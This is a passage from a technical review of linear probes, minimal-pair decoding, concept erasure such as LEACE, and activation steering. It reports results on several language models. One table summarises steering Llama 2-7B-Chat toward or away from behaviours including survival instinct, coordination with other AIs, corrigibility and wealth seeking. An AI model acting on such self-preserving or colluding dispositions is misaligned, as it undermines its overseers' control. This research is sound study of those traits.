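- The *minimal-pair probe* is the same regression, but each activation first has its family's mean subtracted, in testing as well as in training.
- The *structured decoder* takes the average activation for each digit from the families and whitens with a shrunk covariance of the training prompts, following the whitened probe of Marks and Tegmark. It reads single prompts.

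The test questions come from templates that were not in the probes' training data. Guessing would give 0.10. The ranges cover different layers or loops.

| Proportion correct | Standard probe | Structured decoder | Minimal-pair probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.12–0.14 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.75–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13–0.27 | 0.14–0.26 | 0.58–0.99 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.15–0.23 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.92–0.97 |
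| Ouro-2.6B | 0.14–0.17 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.72–0.92 |

Information about the digit had reached the last token in all four models, in a form similar across questions, since the minimal-pair probe worked on new questions. The structured decoder in theory combines the advantages of pairs and whitening, but it did no better than the standard probe.

Because 77 questions is a small sample, Merin also trained single-prompt probes on up to 5,249 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, using one version of each. For the two larger models, Merin added 40,000 problems from a second collection, Orca-Math, for a total of 45,249. The test used 1,000 other GSM8K questions, with full families for 100 to 150 of them.

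| Proportion correct on held-out questions | Single prompt, trained on 5,249 questions | Single prompt, trained on 45,249 questions | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.19 | – | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.36 | – | 0.96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

More data helped, but a wide gap remained, even though the comparison favours the single-prompt probes. For those probes, Merin reports the result from whichever layer did best on the test questions. The 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer of that model exceeded 0.29.

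### How small the digit's effect is

In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten variants of a question was only 5 to 7 per cent of the spread between questions. The digit was also harder to read because context varied strongly in the same directions. The ten digit averages span nine directions, and the variance between questions along these was 6.5 to 11.7 times the average over all directions in Ouro-1.4B, and 15 to 24 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even within these nine directions, the digit's variance was at most about 2 per cent of the context's in Ouro-1.4B and 0.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

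The standard probe does well without this variation. It read the last digits of both numbers at 0.96 to 1.00 on bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", which differ only in their numbers.

Merin also tested whether digits are unusual in lying along such busy directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the digit with a random word caused a much larger change in the activation, along directions that were about equally busy. The standard probe identified the word with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74. This suggests that the digit is hard to read because its effect is small, not because its directions are unusually busy. The evidence from Ouro-2.6B is less clear because the random words in that model also fell along quieter directions.

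### Why whitening did not close the gap

Whitening can remove context only along directions in which the training questions varied. Merin calculated how well the structured decoder should perform if new questions followed a normal distribution with the estimated covariance. The predicted values were 0.75 to 0.92 for Ouro-1.4B and 0.53 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, far above the actual results. New questions must therefore have moved the activation along directions that the training questions did not. This is unsurprising because 77 questions can differ from one another along at most 76 directions, while an activation in Ouro-1.4B has 2,048 entries.

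We can produce the same failure in the two-dimensional example. We add a third coordinate that contains only noise in the training data, so the LDA direction is (1.1, −0.9, 0). In the new questions, context instead varies along the diagonal between the first and third coordinates, again with variance 9. The LDA direction still subtracts the second coordinate, which no longer measures the context, and gives no weight to the third, which now does. Its accuracy is 66 per cent instead of the expected 77, slightly worse than reading along δ without whitening.

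The results with more data fit this explanation, because the extra questions helped most with contexts similar to their own. The last doubling of the training set added less than 0.01 on GSM8K questions, but 0.014 to 0.018 on new questions from Orca-Math, the source of almost all the added problems.

In a further check, Merin included the test question's other variants in the covariance. The structured decoder then read a single prompt at about 0.9. To see why, let S be the covariance from the training questions, c the average effect of a digit, and u the context component of the test question. Without the variants, the context adds uᵀS⁻¹c to the digit's score. The variants all contain u, so including them adds roughly t·uuᵀ to S, where t is their weight in the data. The context's contribution becomes

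uᵀS⁻¹c / (1 + t·uᵀS⁻¹u)

The denominator is largest when S has little variance along u, which is exactly when the training questions didn't cover the new context. Whitening then almost projects u out, which Merin notes amounts to subtracting the family mean. But this requires other versions of the test question, so it doesn't help someone with only one prompt.

Merin compares the problem to a known limit in neuroscience. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes noise in the cortex that "looks exactly like the signal and thus cannot be averaged away" by recording more neurons. The parallel is only partial, because no linear decoder can remove that kind of noise, whereas the covariance check shows that a linear decoder with the right covariance can remove most of the context in these models. But the covariance for a new question isn't available in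 advance.

### One variant or the family mean

The minimal-pair probe uses all ten variants, but a single reference prompt from the same context already cancels u. What it adds is its own noise. Here "noise" means whatever is peculiar to one digit in one question, since the models themselves are deterministic. If each variant has noise covariance E, subtracting the average of j other variants leaves

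(1 + 1/j) E

This is 2E for one reference, 1.5E for two and 1.11E for nine. Subtracting the mean of all ten variants, including the one being read, gives 0.9 times the result of subtracting the mean of the other nine.

The next table shows the formula applied to the two-dimensional example. The prompt is read along δ after subtracting references whose labels are known, so the threshold can account for them. The last column gives Merin's results for Ouro-1.4B, where chance is 0.10 rather than 0.50.

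| References from the same context | Noise variance | Accuracy in the example | Digit in Ouro-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 76% | 0.79–0.84 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 79% | 0.87–0.91 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 83% | 0.92–0.97 |
| Context known exactly | 1 | 84% | – |

One reference does slightly worse here than the LDA direction does with no reference, because the added noise hurts about as much as removing the context helps. It also does worse than comparing two partners, which reaches 92 per cent. The partners' labels are known to be opposite, so their difference is either +δ or −δ, and these two values are twice as far apart as the possible values with one reference.

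Besides adding noise, a single reference contains a digit of its own, and a probe trained on family-centred activations does not correct for that digit's effect. In a later test, Merin always subtracted the variant with one fixed digit, which shifts every reading by about the same amount. Scores across the four models were 0.65 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the family mean. The drop was largest where the digit's effect was weakest, and it depended on which digit was the reference.

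### What presence does and does not imply

A failed single-prompt probe is weak evidence that a value is absent. The copied digit was demonstrably present at the last token, yet most readings from single prompts were below 0.30. Merin limits the claim to the amounts of data tested, so the study doesn't show that the digit is impossible to read from one prompt.

The minimal-pair probe is also not a better decoder for new prompts. Its task is easier because it is given all ten versions of the test question. For decoding the digit in a prompt that arrives alone, the single-prompt figures are the relevant ones.

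Presence in this sense is a modest finding, because almost any change to a prompt alters the later activations somehow. It is more informative that the change looks similar across questions, but this also happens with details that don't matter. Merin added a sentence about benches in a nearby park and varied either its number or a colour word. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe scored 0.96 to 1.00 on the number and 0.99 to 1.00 on the colour, although changing the number almost never changed the first token of the answer.

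This also makes a successful probe weaker evidence. A probe that seems to read a computed sum may be reading traces of the numbers being added. It is still unknown whether values that a language model computes show the same gap between single prompts and pairs. In small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, a computed value showed no gap, but those prompts had no varied context to obscure the value.

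Being able to read a value from an activation also doesn't show that the model uses it. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". From layer 12 onwards, the unnamed country could be read from the last token's activation with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00. But through layer 20, replacing that whole activation with one from a prompt about a city in another country changed the answer in at most 5 per cent of cases. The same replacement at the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 per cent of cases.

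Miglani and colleagues found a similar gap for code. DiffuCoder solved 15 of 30 tasks without intervention and 14 when they added the direction that points from failing to passing programs. Adding the opposite direction reduced the number to 5.

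## Which direction suits steering, erasure and detection

Brain researchers had to choose between a mean difference and a classifier's direction well before interpretability researchers did. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the goal. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a process originates, while someone building a device to communicate with a paralysed patient needs to read the patient's mental state as accurately as possible.

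The surgeon needs the pattern, δ in the model of a pair, and the device needs the filter, the LDA direction.

### Computing the pattern from the filter

Give each prompt a label c, which is ½ for positive prompts and −½ for negative ones, with equally many of each. The pattern comes from predicting each coordinate of the activation h from c, one coordinate at a time. The slopes are Cov(h, c)/Var(c). The filter comes from predicting c from all coordinates at once, which gives T⁻¹Cov(h, c), where T is the total covariance. Multiplying the filter by T leaves Cov(h, c), so

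pattern ∝ T × filter

*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* maps the brain areas behind a decoder using the general formula by Haufe and colleagues, which also multiplies by the inverse covariance of the decoder's outputs. For a single concept, that inverse covariance is a number, so it affects only the vector's length.

With these labels, the pattern is exactly the difference of class means. To see when it is also the concept shift, write h = cδ + r, where r is everything else in the activation. The pattern is then

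δ + Cov(r, c)/Var(c)

It equals δ if r is uncorrelated with the label. The second term contains any context gap between the classes and any companion effect. Matched pairs remove only the context gap.

In the two-dimensional example, someone who took the filter's weights, (1.1, −0.9), to show where the concept is represented would wrongly conclude that the second coordinate contains it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the same problem in brain recordings, where decoders give weight to sources with no relevant signal only because this cancels correlated noise.

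For any vector w, the product Tw is the covariance between the activations and the score w·h. It has the same direction as the mean difference only if w is parallel to the least-squares filter. Multiplying by T therefore doesn't recover the pattern from a heavily penalised or half-trained probe. Researchers who have labels can compute the mean difference directly, so the conversion is more useful for a probe that someone else trained, or for one trained without labels, as in contrast-consistent search.

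Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction. Fel and colleagues point out that the encoder, which computes how active a component is, acts as a filter, and the decoder, which writes the component back into the activation, acts as a pattern. They recommend using the encoder's direction to detect a concept and the decoder's to specify what a model should not rely on.

### Erasing a concept

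Researchers sometimes edit activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a concept, for example to stop a model from using gender or to test whether it depends on grammatical information. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the class means are equal if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.

If two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor on a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression. Any linear predictor gives both classes the same average score, and by Jensen's inequality, its average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score. A constant predictor with that score therefore does at least as well. If the means differ, a small step from the best constant predictor along the mean difference lowers the logistic loss, as in the first step of training a probe.

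A linear edit therefore removes the concept, in this sense, exactly when it maps the mean difference δ to zero. Projecting out the pattern does this. Projecting out a unit filter q leaves a mean difference of δ − (q·δ)q, which is zero only if q is parallel to the pattern. The next table shows the results of each edit in the two-dimensional example with normally distributed context and noise.

| Edit | Distance left between class means | Best accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change to the activation |
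|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 77% | 0 |
| Project out the filter | 1.27 | 58% | 1.7 |
| Project out the pattern | 0 | 50% | 6.5 |
| LEACE | 0 | 50% | 2.8 |

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses both directions. With w = T⁻¹Δ as the filter, Δ as the difference of class means and h̄ as the overall mean, the formula for two classes simplifies to

h − [w·(h − h̄) / (w·Δ)] Δ

LEACE subtracts a multiple of the pattern, using the filter to determine how much. In the example, with activations measured from their overall mean, projecting out the pattern sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with 0.82 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of the context in the first. This keeps much of the context that the plain projection removes. Among linear edits that equalise the class means, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change.

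*LEACE* compares its method with an older one, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a classifier, projects out its directions and repeats. The test uses BERT, a language model, with 18 parts of speech as the classes. After 20 rounds, the older method had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17, the largest number of directions in which 18 class means can differ. Removing a classifier's directions leaves part of each difference between class means, which the next classifier can still use.

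A second experiment, which erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, shows the benefit of using the filter. LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Spectral attribute removal, a similar method that does not adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. If the researchers had used only spectral attribute removal, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

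*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not extend to AUROC, the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. A linear score can be informative by this measure even when the class means are equal. Suppose nine out of ten positive prompts score 1, the tenth scores −9, and all negative prompts score 0. Both means are zero, yet the AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of a balanced set correctly. Logistic regression would not find this score because its loss heavily penalizes the one extreme error.

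Two classes can also have equal means over a whole dataset but different means within parts of it. In the earlier truth example, removing the average shift, (2, 0), leaves a shift of (0, 3) for affirmative statements and (0, −3) for negated ones, so a classifier used only on affirmative statements could still separate true from false. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each group of the task.

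### From the whitened direction to the principal component

Fel and colleagues tested directions between the filter and the pattern, and beyond the pattern, on a version of Waterbirds, an image dataset for classifying land birds and water birds. In their 2,066 training images, every land bird appears on land and every water bird on water, so a classifier can fit the training labels from the background alone. The test images show each of 256 birds on both backgrounds. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

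The researchers froze a vision model, DINOv2, and trained a classifier on its activations, adding a penalty for relying on a chosen background direction v. They did not steer with v, but there is still a clear reason to use the background's pattern as v. When the background changes, the activation moves along that pattern, and a linear classifier with weights s ignores the change only if s is orthogonal to the pattern. Being orthogonal to the filter isn't enough. In the two-dimensional example, s = (0.9, 1.1) is orthogonal to the filter (1.1, −0.9), but the classifier's score still changes by 1.8 when the concept changes.

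For the main comparison, the mean difference came from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so it is a mean of paired differences. Penalising this direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90 per cent, while penalising the direction of a logistic regression probe fitted to the same images gave about 80 per cent.

To see what lies between and beyond these directions, the researchers used *continuum regression*, a method from 1990. For unit vectors v, it maximises

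(squared correlation of v·h with the label) × (variance of v·h)^γ

γ = 0 gives the whitened direction and γ = 1 gives the mean difference. As γ grows beyond 1, the variance dominates and v turns towards the first principal component of the activations, which does not depend on the labels.

| γ | Direction | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitened | About 61% with a linear classifier, 63% with a nonlinear one |
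| 1 to 2 | Mean difference and somewhat beyond | Plateau |
| Above 2 | Turning towards the principal component | Declining |

The nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than with the mean difference, while the linear classifier did not improve. The mean difference is therefore one of a range of directions that work about equally well. Fel and colleagues prefer it because it has a simple formula.

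The very low scores at γ = 0 may exaggerate the harm from whitening. The researchers estimated these directions on a validation set of 512 images, and each activation has 384 entries. Without regularisation, 512 images are too few to estimate the inverse covariance well. If the true variance were equal in all directions, the estimated whitened direction would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with the correct one. The penalty also scales with the squared activation along v, so at a fixed setting it is weaker along the low-variance directions that whitening favours. Estimation error or a weak penalty could account for some of the gap, but neither explains why accuracy falls again at high γ.

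### Steering by the mean difference

Fel and colleagues also cite John Hewitt's 2026 essay, *Distinguishing forms from estimators in interp, or, why steer by difference-of-means?*, for separating the form of an intervention from the estimator. Adding the same vector to every activation is one form of intervention. The mean difference and the classifier's weights are two estimators that can supply the vector.

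Im and Li give a theoretical reason to use the mean difference for this form. Their theorem, described earlier, concerns the squared distance between each steered negative activation and its positive partner. If d is a paired difference with mean d̄, then for any steering vector v

average of ‖d − v‖² = average of ‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. This is a basic property of averages and holds for any data, but it depends on the choice of squared error. Minimising the absolute error in each coordinate would give the median difference instead. Only an experiment can show whether an activation close to its positive partner produces the desired behaviour.

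Im and Li ran that experiment on Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering at layer 13. For multiple-choice questions, they used a validation set to choose each vector's multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3. For open-ended questions, they used multipliers of 1 and −1, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The last two columns show the average rating with a multiplier of 1 minus the average rating with a multiplier of −1.

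| Behaviour | Accuracy: mean difference | Accuracy: classifier | Accuracy: principal component of differences | Rating change: mean difference | Rating change: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74% | 52% | 48% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90% | 82% | 68% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 64% | 50% | 48% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
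| Refusal | 90% | 80% | 64% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 80% | 36% | 32% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 64% | 44% | 58% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 62% | 54% | 56% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

The mean difference was best for all seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions, averaging 75 per cent, compared with 57 for the classifier and 53 for the principal component. It was also best for all seven when the researchers subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviour.

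This comparison tests the length of the vectors as well as their direction. For corrigibility, the classifier's vector was similar in direction to the mean difference but much shorter. Im and Li followed earlier practice and set its length to the standard deviation of the activations along it. Activations tend to vary little along a classifier's direction, so this rule makes its vector short. In the two-dimensional example, the filter would have a length of 1.3 and move the activation by 1.0 along δ, half the full concept shift. A multiplier of up to 3 may not always make up for this.

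On open-ended questions, the classifier did better for three of the seven behaviours, by a wide margin for corrigibility. This may be because later layers read the concept through a filter w, in which case adding a vector v changes their reading by w·v. For a given length of v, this change is largest when v points along w. In the example, a vector of length 2 changes the filter's score by 2.2 if it points along δ and by 2.8 if it points along the filter. But a probe's filter may not be the one the model uses, and a push along it also moves the second coordinate, which contains only context and noise. Im and Li did not match the lengths of the vectors, so the results don't show whether direction or length gave the classifier its advantage.

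Adding the mean difference can also weaken a behaviour the model already shows. On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model preferred the desired answer, it lowered that answer's average probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier's vector raised the probability by 1 to 12 points. If the two activations in a pair differ by δ, the positive one already lies δ/2 from their midpoint, and adding δ moves it to 3δ/2, well beyond the examples that defined the vector. A shorter vector overshoots less. One remedy would be to use a filter to identify which activations need steering and a pattern to steer them, much as LEACE uses the filter to determine how much to subtract.

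### Perfect detection with failed steering

A mean difference can also detect a concept perfectly but steer the wrong way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B-it on questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented entities. Adding the mean invented-entity activation minus the mean real-entity activation made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

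This fits the definition of a pattern. The two sets of prompts differ in whether the entity exists, not in whether the model refuses. Adding their mean difference should make an activation look more like one for an invented entity, and the model usually makes up an answer about such entities. To steer towards refusal, researchers need a contrast in which refusal changes.

Galeone and colleagues built such a direction from the unembedding, the model's final layer. They averaged the rows for words that often begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "The" and "Yes". This refusal direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the mean difference and 0.12 with a second detection direction, which they built from the unembedding by contrasting cautious and confident opening words. Unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of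 about 0.02 in absolute value.

Rotating the second detection direction by 15° towards refusal gave a vector that worked fairly well on new questions:

| Questions | Refused without steering | Refused with the rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible invented facts | 13% | 60% |

It caused one false refusal in 55 questions about real things. An earlier comparison of rotation angles used only 20 invented and 20 real entities, too few to show that 15° is better than other angles.

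Both detection directions separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity was only 0.11. With so many dimensions, very different directions can detect the same thing, so high accuracy does little to identify the one that controls behaviour.

The angle between a detection direction and a steering direction doesn't predict whether steering works either. Galeone and colleagues also studied whether the model puts formatting marks around JSON, a data format. One direction from the unembedding detected the marks, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed them from every answer. But the mean difference between activations with and without the marks was nearly orthogonal to that direction. The mean difference and the steering direction were also nearly orthogonal for made-up answers, even though those were hard to steer and formatting was easy.

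The place in the network where probes detect a concept best is also not reliably the best place to intervene. In BERT, *LEACE* found that erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although probes detected it best at earlier layers. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) compared ways of choosing a few attention heads to steer refusal, sycophancy and writing style. In three language models, choosing heads by their measured causal effect on the response consistently worked better than choosing them with probes.
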